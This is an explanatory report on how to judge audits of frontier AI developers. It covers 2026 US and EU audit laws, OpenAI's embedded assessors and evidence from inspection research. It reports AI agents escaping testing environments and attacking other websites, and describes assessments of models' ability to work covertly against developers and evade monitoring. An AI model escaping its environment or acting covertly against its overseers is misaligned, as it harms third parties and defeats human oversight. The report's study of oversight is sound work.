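# Measuring the effectiveness of supervisory audits of frontier AI developers

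## Who audits frontier AI developers, and what the audits are for

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. In an audit, an independent party examines a developer's systems and practices against stated claims, standards or laws. No American state required such an audit before July 2026. Developers had outside researchers test particular models, but chose the researchers and set the terms themselves.

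In the second half of 2026, Illinois made a yearly audit compulsory from 2028, and California passed two laws on who may act as an auditor. In the same period, six companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to outside checks, and OpenAI agreed to let four research organisations work inside the company. These measures were partly a response to a run of incidents that summer. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other organisations' websites. The best-known target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

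The most obvious measure of whether these audits work is how many have taken place. The main alternative is how many problems auditors have found and developers have fixed. How well either number measures effectiveness depends on who does the audits, what powers they have, and what happens to their reports.

### Auditors and supervisors

When a developer hires an auditor, the two agree in a contract on what the auditor may examine. The auditor writes a report, but if the developer does nothing in response, the auditor can do little more than complain or decline the next job. Supervision is continuing oversight of a company by a body that can demand information and require correction. For example, when bank examiners find weak controls, their agency can order the bank to fix them. A supervisory audit combines the two. An outside party examines the developer, and a body with legal powers receives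 the results and can act on them. Few of the arrangements in place in 2026 fully meet that description.

The effectiveness of auditing can be judged for one audit, one auditor or a whole programme. An audit is good if the auditors looked in the right places and found the problems that were there. An auditor is good if its work is consistently sound over many audits and it stays independent of the companies it examines. An audit programme is all the audits carried out under one law, agreement or authority. It can fail even when every audit in it is sound, because no auditor examined the riskiest developer or because nobody acted on the reports. Counts of audits and fixes are measures of programmes, and they are of little use for judging whether a particular auditor did a particular job well.

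### What the laws require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The Act's audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

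The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, not the safety of the models as a whole. That section requires the developer to publish a report with each new model and to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks (roughly, single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage), what capability thresholds it uses and how it reduces the risks it identifies. The Act lists the topics the framework must cover but lets the developer set the thresholds. The auditor therefore largely checks whether a company has followed its own framework, and a company with a lax framework could pass.

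The reporting rules are more detailed. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls, and describe the method and the kinds of information used to reach its conclusions. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, unredacted, but may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

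The Act does little to ensure that developers correct the problems an audit finds. The auditor can add recommendations, but no clause requires the developer to adopt them, respond to them or let anyone test a fix. However, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation, so an auditor who records a deviation may also be giving the Attorney General evidence for a case. No audit is due before 2028, so it is unknown how often the Attorney General would bring such cases. From January 2029 the emergency management agency must also send the legislature a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but that report need not include any figures on audits. Anyone who wants to count audits or findings in Illinois will have to collect the redacted reports from the developers' websites.

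California regulated auditors before requiring audits. SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not require outside audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the expertise, while empowering government bodies to check their claims. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that supply some of the checkers.

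One of them, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" must register first. The term means an audit of the internal controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The auditor gives the report to the audited company and must disclose what was not examined and where access was inadequate. Where appropriate, the auditor must also describe measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, but the company does not have to carry them out.

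SB 813 adds an upper tier of auditor, the independent verification organisation, which the state's Government Operations Agency designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to write procedures for suspending an organisation over problems such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or doubtful competence. Each organisation reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it need not list the audits it did or what it found. Developers don't have to hire one, but they have a legal incentive to do so, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that its maker underwent an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Together, the two laws give California almost no way to judge the audit programme as a whole, although they provide decent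 means of judging individual auditors.

Newsom then sped up the timetable with an executive order on 18 September. Criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028, and the agency must complete the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. The order also called for advice on whether the state should require frontier companies to host a verification organisation in their offices for regular audits, as reported in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

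The advice, from a panel of four experts, came out on 18 November. They want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. They also recommend licensing auditors and want the state to consider assigning them to developers, so that companies no longer pick their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this is law, and legislators cannot propose bills on it until they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, and Transparency Coalition expects the study to lead to a bill in early 2027, according to its article *These three states laid the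 foundation for third-party audits*.

The European Commission comes closest to being a full supervisor. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, companies that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different kinds of task) with "systemic risk" must test those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act does not require yearly outside audits of these models, but Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request that a company reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access or ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose these fines from August 2026. Those articles do not require it to publish its results. The Commission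 also decides when to evaluate, so a year without evaluations could mean that it saw no cause for concern or that it did not look.

### What the companies have promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. An article in the National Law Review lays out its four layers:

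- controls on the capabilities and behaviour of models during training and deployment
- an internal team that determines whether those controls work and whether the company is remedying the problems it knows of
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls and the monitoring work as intended
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the internal and external reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems in them

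The accord is the only American arrangement of the year that makes someone responsible for correcting problems. It is also the only one without enforcement, since it carries no penalties and names no agency to check compliance. It sets no standards for who may be an auditor and does not require anything to be published, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. It also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

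Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to go further by allowing embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match him, the news agency ANI reported. Both commitments are voluntary, and no law specifies what Anthropic's evaluators must examine, what they may publish or what the company must then correct.

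OpenAI announced its first agreements in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will do:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will examine selected models, some of them unreleased, for the ability to work covertly against their developers' intentions, and will judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
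- METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, will run two assessments, one of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and one of monitoring. Both concern OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI itself runs late in training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models while they train. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish as well.

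Depending on the job, assessors can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk with the responsible engineers. They may publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential material. Neither ITPro nor Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* mentions a commitment by OpenAI to fix the problems assessors find or to let them test the fixes.

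Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but other researchers complain that the assessors have too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's published terms partly support her account. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to walk back.

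OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also has a process for giving assessors statements about things they learned informally. This is fair up to a point, since some company has to go first, but what assessors can find depends on their access. Source code and training data can show how a safeguard is supposed to work, but talking to the engineer who maintains it may be the only way to learn that people switch it off when it slows them down. An employee is less likely to mention this if they have to be on a list or wait while the assessor calls the company.

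### From an audit to lower risk

These arrangements also differ in purpose, which affects what counts as success. An Illinois audit checks a developer's claims. If the auditor is careful and the developer has kept its promises, a report of no deviations is a good result. The embedded assessments are partly meant to discover unknown problems; OpenAI writes of helping assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". If these assessors find nothing, either the system is sound or they missed something, and readers can't tell which from the report alone.

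Either way, nobody pays for audits for the sake of having reports. The hope is that they lead to lower risk, and for an audit that turns up a problem the path runs through five steps:

1. An auditor carries out an audit. Coverage is the share of developers, systems or risk areas that audits have examined.
2. The auditor finds a problem. A problem on record is a finding, and its severity is how much harm it could cause if the developer left it alone. A problem that was present and that the auditor did not record is a missed problem. The detection rate is the share of the problems present that the audit finds.
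3. The developer responds. It may dispute the finding, accept the risk or correct the problem, and the correction is called remediation. The closure rate is the share of findings that someone has marked as resolved.
4. Someone other than the developer tests the correction and confirms that it works. Only then is it a verified fix.
5. Risk falls.

The chain can break at any step. Suppose an auditor finds that a monitoring system misses agents' attempts to reach the open internet through one tool. The developer blocks that tool and marks the finding as resolved. If agents can make the same attempt through another tool, the closure rate is 100% but the risk has barely changed. The fourth step matters because someone who reran the test with other tools would notice this.

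The American arrangements neglect the step of verifying that problems have been fixed. Illinois requires the audit and a public record of deviations, then relies on embarrassment and the threat of a penalty. California's AB 1405 goes no further than suggested remedies. The accord has a board committee to see that the company acts and an internal team to check, but a check by the developer's own staff is not independent verification. The Illinois Act leaves it to the auditor whether to retest last year's problems, though a sensible auditor would. The European Commission can press for a correction and then evaluate the model again if it chooses.

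The two rival measures cover different points on this path. The number of audits completed belongs to the first step and is an output measure, which tracks what an overseer does. Outcome measures are at the far end and track what changes in the world, such as fewer harmful incidents. The number of problems found and fixed falls in between, because a finding is still the auditor's product but a fix changes something inside the developer. A fix is evidence of lower risk only to the extent that the problem was serious and the fix lasts.

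The first argument for counting audits is that the count is hard to dispute. A legally required audit either took place or did not, and in Illinois anyone will be able to check. The count does not depend on how many problems a developer had, so it does not penalise an auditor for examining a well-run company. A company that expects an auditor every year may also fix problems before the auditor arrives, and the count captures this effect, which a tally of problems leaves out. For a new programme, the first thing to establish is whether the audits are happening, because every later step depends on them.

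One argument for counting problems found and fixed, rather than audits completed, is that a programme can complete every planned audit and change nothing, because the audits are shallow or because they are thorough but ignored. Repairing a safeguard is at least the kind of change that makes an incident less likely. The measure also gives both sides something to do after the report arrives, which matters most where the law barely covers that stage, as in Illinois and California.

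The small number of developers limits both measures. Six companies signed the accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mostly makes chips. If six developers came under the Illinois Act, there would be at most six audits a year, whatever their quality, and one missed audit would cut coverage from 100% to 83%. There will be more findings than audits, but a single troubled company could supply most of them, and the total would then reflect that company more than the programme.

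Small numbers make outcome measures even less reliable. Suppose that these companies together have three serious incidents a year on average, that the incidents occur independently, and that an audit programme halves that average. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, there would still be about a 19% chance of three or more incidents the following year. If the programme had no effect, there would be about a 20% chance of one incident or none. One year's figures could therefore easily mislead in either direction, and several years' figures would mix the effect of the audits with that of much more capable models. Small numbers do make it possible for one person to read every published audit report in full within a week, whereas a regulator with thousands of workplaces to inspect could not do the same.

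## Judging a programme by the audits it completes

Completed audits can be measured in several ways, including as a total for the year or as coverage, the share of developers, models or other units audited. A coverage figure means very little unless its unit is stated. Suppose a developer runs eight models, and its auditor examines only the newest one, and only for the risk that criminals will use it in cyberattacks. Coverage is 100% if the unit is the developer, 12.5% if it is the model, and lower still if it is each pairing of a model with a type of risk.

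A programme can also count auditor hours, which measure effort, or grade the depth of its audits by what the auditors could see and how hard they tested it. Longer audits are often deeper, but a team could spend 500 hours on a company's written policies and never look at a log of what its models did.

British workplace inspection shows why the number of inspections completed is a limited measure of oversight. Almond and Esbester (2018), in *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety*, report that annual inspections fell 95%, from 481,000 in 1975 to 23,470 in 2013–14. Oversight may have collapsed, but the high totals of the 1970s included many visits that achieved little. In 1972, when visits were still the main daily work of most inspectors, a government-commissioned review described them as often "brief, superficial" and unproductive.

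### When the law sets the number

Under the Illinois Act, the number of audits due each year equals the number of large frontier developers. If every company complies, the count of completed audits reaches that number in the first year and then rises only when another company grows large enough to qualify. A thorough audit and a careless one each add one to the count, so it measures whether companies have met their duty to hire an auditor, but not whether the audits are good or improving.

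The number of completed audits is still worth publishing, because it would expose any company that skips its audit. It is more informative where companies can decline an audit, as with California's verification organisations. But companies that expect a good result have more reason to volunteer, so the number could rise without including the developers that most need an audit.

### Evidence that inspection lowers harm

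Completing every planned audit would be a good result in itself if audits reliably reduced harm. There is no evidence yet that they do this for AI developers, but there is some from fields where inspectors visit enough companies for researchers to compare those with more and less oversight.

Ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a note on research into the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency. Safety agencies often inspect workplaces that are dangerous or have just had an accident. These workplaces may have more injuries than others even if the inspections help. They may also improve after an unusually bad year without an inspection.

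California offered a way round this problem because its state agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces, all in high-injury industries, with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. It used data from 1996 to 2006 on workers' compensation claims, which employees file when they are hurt at work. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspected businesses lost sales, cut jobs or closed more often.

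The random selection makes this study stronger than most, but it isn't a true randomised trial. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew businesses, so they built a comparison group by matching businesses on industry, region and other features. Each comparison business had to have gone at least two years without an inspection. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip selected businesses, and some of those may have ended up in the comparison group. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor's review of the paper rates the causal evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the fall.

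Bank supervision provides evidence of what happens when oversight largely stops. In 1983 the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. These associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans. Of the 48 people in the body's supervision division, 37 quit rather than move, and only two field supervisors remained for nearly 500 thrifts. The move was unrelated to the thrifts' condition, and federally chartered thrifts in other regions followed the same rules under normal supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) could therefore treat the move as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*.

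The thrifts that lost their supervisors took more risks, as detailed in a 2018 version of the paper. By the end of 1985, risky property investments made up about 7 percentage points more of their assets than they otherwise would have. These thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster than thrifts elsewhere and used accounting tricks to make their capital look stronger. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, though they describe the calculation as naive. Commercial banks in the same region, which had other supervisors, showed no similar rise in risk. In early 1986, other districts lent staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the thrifts stopped adding risk.

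In the same episode, the number of examinations per thrift fell by only 28% after the move, but most of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day, when several days had been normal. The count alone would therefore have missed much of the loss of supervision.

Regulators rarely lose most of their supervisors at once, so smaller differences in attention are also worth studying. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each regional district, so a bank can receive extra attention merely because its neighbours are small. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) matched these top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower by size in their own districts. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less when their industry did badly, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn less.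 All large banks get examined, but supervisors put more effort into some than others, so this is evidence for counting hours rather than examinations.

Workplace studies as a whole also suggest that inspection helps. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies and found that the risk of injury was 25% lower at inspected workplaces, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 43%. The two most recent studies alone gave a reduction of 11%. Nearly all the research was observational, and results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor forecast of any new programme's effect.

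### More inspections, little change in pollution

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits and too few inspectors to enforce them. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state regulator to randomly assign 481 of 960 high-polluting plants to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 got at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, according to J-PAL's summary of the trial. That comes to about three a year, more than twice as many as the other plants received. The regulator's own engineers and scientists did the inspections, whereas the same researchers' 2013 experiment used private auditors.

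Plants that received the extra inspections complied with the pollution limits only slightly more often than the others. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the inspectors went to the wrong plants. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator chose itself.

When the regulator was free to choose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most as often as ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues modelled these choices and estimated, from a simulation and not directly from the trial, that the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better monitoring could have improved its choices.

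A regulator that judged itself by inspections completed would have called the trial a great success because the total had more than doubled, even though nearly all the plants that exceeded the limits were still doing so.

### Why the results differ

The inspections in California and the extra ones in Gujarat both went to sites chosen at random, so random choice alone can't explain why the first set helped and the second hardly did. The difference probably depends more on what would have happened without them. In California, the researchers compared sites inspected recently with sites that had not been inspected for at least two years. In Gujarat, the regulator was already visiting the worst plants often, so extra visits there added little, and many of the other plants had less pollution to cut. Earlier reviews cited by Schubert and colleagues found that a company's first inspection improves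 compliance the most. The thrifts may have reacted so strongly because their supervision fell from normal to almost none.

Choosing the right targets can matter in rich countries too. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied planned workplace safety inspections in the United States between 2001 and 2010. They concluded that OSHA could have prevented many more injuries with the same number of inspections if it had picked different workplaces.

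How thoroughly auditors investigate also matters. California requires employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries. The research organisation RAND found that inspectors enforcing this rule often did no more than read the document. When inspectors investigated further and found that employers had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or look into the causes of injuries, the average injury rate at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years, the trade magazine ISHN reported. At a workplace with 100 employees, that is about one injury fewer each year, according to Insurance Journal (2012). But inspectors cited employers for such failures in only about 5% of inspections.

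Some of the improvement may have happened anyway, since inspectors are more likely to find such failures when a workplace is going through a bad period. Still, inspectors can't tell from a safety manual whether anyone follows it, and a visit to read the manual counts as one inspection, just as a visit to watch people work does.

The third difference is what happens to a company that ignores the inspector. Schubert and colleagues report that inspections work better when penalties are high. Inspections that end with an order to make specific changes are also more effective than those that don't. These comparisons are imperfect, because some companies fix problems as soon as an inspector points them out and never receive an order or a fine.

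Authority may also explain much of what happened to the thrifts. Their regulator had separate examiners and supervisors. Examiners checked the accounts but could not ask for corrections. Supervisors could judge the quality of a thrift's loans and managers, and could press its board to make changes. Nearly all the supervisors left, but fewer of the examiners did. Kandrac and Schlusche cannot separate the effects of the two losses, so their results don't establish that examination would reduce risk without someone who can demand changes.

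### Weighting inspections and grading audits

A plain count of inspections can be improved by giving some more credit than others. OSHA used to count a quick check of a building site and a long investigation of a chemical plant as one inspection each. In 2015 it began to weight inspections by the time they took. In 2019 it revised the weights to also reflect each inspection's likely effect on safety, so that inspections of more serious hazards counted for more.

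Suppose a simple inspection is worth one point and a complex one is worth five. An office that does ten complex inspections then scores the same as an office that does 50 simple ones, instead of appearing to do a fifth of the work. These weights make totals fairer to compare and reduce the temptation to do only short, easy inspections. However, they are based on what an agency expects an inspection to achieve, so an inspector who misses every hazard during a complex inspection still earns all five points.

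*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend on how long the audit lasts, what the auditors can see and which methods they use.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Ability to query several versions of a system, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and actual practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
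| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Careless safety work; selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
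| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computing systems; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels show how much a favourable report is worth. After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might find no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but would have relied heavily on the company's own description of the system. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that staff had followed the rules for releasing the model.

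Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Six completed audits could therefore cost $2 million or well over $10 million, depending on their level.

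Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations that OpenAI has since engaged as embedded assessors. These organisations could gain work if developers bought deeper audits. They are also among the few with direct experience of what auditors can learn from different kinds of access.

An AAL describes what an audit could have found but doesn't measure how good the auditors were at finding it. A single grade can also hide uneven access. OpenAI shows some of its embedded assessors source code, which goes beyond AAL-1, but the restricted access to employees that Von Arx described fell short of AAL-2, which includes interviews with staff in several departments. Publishing each assessor's access alongside the grade would be more useful.

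### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The studies give some reason to expect that a first round of compulsory audits will do good. Developers in Illinois will go from no required audit to one a year, and the Californian and thrift studies both compare some oversight with very little. The Gujarat trial suggests that a second audit each year might not help as much as the first.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI audits. Workplace injuries are common and often have familiar causes, such as a missing machine guard, that inspectors can recognise, while catastrophic AI incidents are rare and auditors are still working out what to test for. Researchers also can't repeat these studies on AI developers, because there are too few of them to divide into groups and compare.

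The thrift study is a closer match in one way, because it is about how much risk managers choose to take. An AI developer that expects outsiders to read its records might be slower to release a model that worries its own safety staff. But thrift supervisors could press a board to change course, while an Illinois auditor can only record a deviation and recommend a remedy, as a thrift examiner would. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the audit requirement. The workplace evidence suggests that such a small penalty would do little on its own, although bad publicity might do more. The European Commission is closer to the thrift supervisors because it can impose much larger fines.

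Choosing which companies to inspect was central in Gujarat, but that choice hardly arises when every large developer must have an audit. Auditors must instead decide which models, tools and teams to examine within each company. If they sampled at random from hundreds of internal systems, they could spend most of their time on harmless ones. To target well, they need to know where the risks are, but the developer holds most of that information and could steer them towards its best-run projects. A sensible auditor would concentrate on the systems that look most dangerous and keep some time for random checks, so that the company can't predict everything they examine.

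An audit of one project will not necessarily improve a developer's other projects. Schubert and colleagues cite an American study in which inspections at one of a company's sites did not necessarily make its other sites safer. AI developers are more centralised than companies with many factories, so a correction may spread more easily between projects, but an auditor would have to check whether it had.

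A yearly count also fits AI poorly because AI systems change quickly, whereas a factory may keep much the same machines from one year to the next. If a developer released six models in a year and had only one audited, coverage would be 100% by company but about 17% by release. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger further reviews, and automated monitoring would track systems' behaviour in between.

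With so few developers, a regulator could replace the single total with a table. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. With six developers, the table would have 24 boxes. Each box could show the date of the last audit, the level of assurance it reached and any access the developer refused. If auditors completed all six yearly audits but reached AAL-2 in only nine boxes, coverage would be 100% by company and 38% by this stricter standard. Next year's auditors could start with the other 15 boxes.

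## Judging a programme by the problems it finds

Overseers often cite the number of problems they have found as evidence about the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, has completed two rounds of cybersecurity inspections since 2022 and found "hundreds of performance deficiencies", according to its internal watchdog, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026). The watchdog treats these findings as a reason to continue the oversight. But the total could mean the plants have poor cybersecurity, or that the inspectors are good at finding small faults.

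More than 30 years ago, NRC and industry officials claimed that nuclear plants had become safer over the previous decade. But an Associated Press review, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991), found that the number of violations leading to fines had stayed fairly constant. Both could have been right, because the number of fines might not have changed if plants committed fewer violations but inspectors caught a larger share of them.

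### The arithmetic behind the count

The number of findings that a programme can expect is the product of three quantities:

**expected findings = audits × problems present per audit × detection rate**

The detection rate here is for all the audits together. The formula follows from the definitions, so it holds for any programme whose findings are all real problems. If auditors record false alarms, those add to the total.

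Suppose that two programmes, A and B, each complete ten audits a year.

| Programme and year | Problems per audit | Detection rate | Findings | Missed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first year | 20 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
| B, first year | 4 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| A, second year | 10 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| B, second year | 8 | 20% | 16 | 64 |

In the first year both programmes report 20 findings, but A misses nine times as many problems as B. In the second year A's findings rise by half, even though its developers have half as many problems as before and its auditors miss far fewer. B's findings fall by a fifth, while the number of problems it misses more than triples. Someone who saw only the findings would think that problems were increasing under A and decreasing under B, when the opposite is true.

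The count also varies by chance. If A's auditors have a 10% chance of finding each of 200 problems, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the first-year total is about four. A change from 20 findings to 24 might therefore be due to chance alone.

Economists who study monitoring know this problem well. Buechel and Muehlheusser note in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* that outsiders often see only the misbehaviour that was detected, not how much there was or how closely anyone was watching.

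The detection rate is likely to change quickly at AI developers because auditors' access and testing methods are both new. An auditor who sees a company's source code for the first time will probably find problems that have existed for years, so the number of findings would rise in the year that oversight improved. For the same reason, a developer that gives its auditors wide access may look worse than one that shows them little.

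### Estimating violations and detection separately

In the late 1980s the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a statistical method, detection-controlled estimation, that tries to separate how often violations happen from how often inspectors notice them. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, applied it to more than 1,000 NRC inspections. He gave a more general treatment the next year in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

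1. Write an equation for the probability that a violation occurs, *p*. This depends on features of the plant, such as its age.
2. Write another equation for the probability that the inspector detects a violation if there is one, *q*. This depends on features of the inspection, such as who carried it out.
3. Combine the two. A recorded violation requires both a violation and a detection, so its probability is *pq*. A clean report can mean that there was no violation, which has probability 1 − *p*, or that the inspector missed one, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). Together these come to 1 − *pq*.
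4. Find the values in the two equations that make the actual pattern of recorded violations and clean reports most likely.

The method can separate the equations because each uses different facts. Suppose two inspectors visit similar plants. One records violations on 30% of visits and the other on 15%. Because the plants are similar, the first inspector probably detects twice as large a share of violations as the second.

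But this comparison doesn't show how good either inspector is. Their detection rates could be 60% and 30%, with violations at half of the visits, or 90% and 45%, with violations at only a third. Choosing between these possibilities requires assumptions about the mathematical form of the equations, or outside information.

The nuclear study used a more elaborate version, which modelled the number of violations in each inspection period and allowed a violation that one inspector missed to persist until the next inspection. Feinstein also studied whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants. He found significant variation between individual NRC inspectors, according to Macher, Mayo and Nickerson's later study of drug inspections, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*. A plant's record therefore depended partly on which inspector it had.

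*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) shows what the method can do with more data. It uses 2,267 audited American tax returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. Tax examiners often find only part of the income a person has hidden, so Feinstein changed the second equation to estimate the fraction detected. The average examiner found about half of the hidden income. Feinstein therefore estimated total evasion by multiplying the detected amount by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

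Feinstein estimated that evasion cost the government $83.7 billion in 1987, and the Internal Revenue Service had estimated $84.9 billion using a different method. The agency based most of its own multipliers on a 1976 study, in which a second group of examiners rechecked some returns using records that the first group did not have. The agreement between the two estimates makes the overall level more believable.

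Other results were less stable. Senior examiners' estimated detection rate was lower than that of their junior colleagues in 1982 (37% against 50%) but higher in 1985 (52% against 34%). Feinstein suggested that senior examiners had improved, though such a large reversal in three years might also reflect weaknesses in the model. Examiners may also search harder when a return looks suspicious. When Feinstein allowed for this in the 1982 data, the differences between examiners shrank, but their detection rates still ranged from 40% to 70%.

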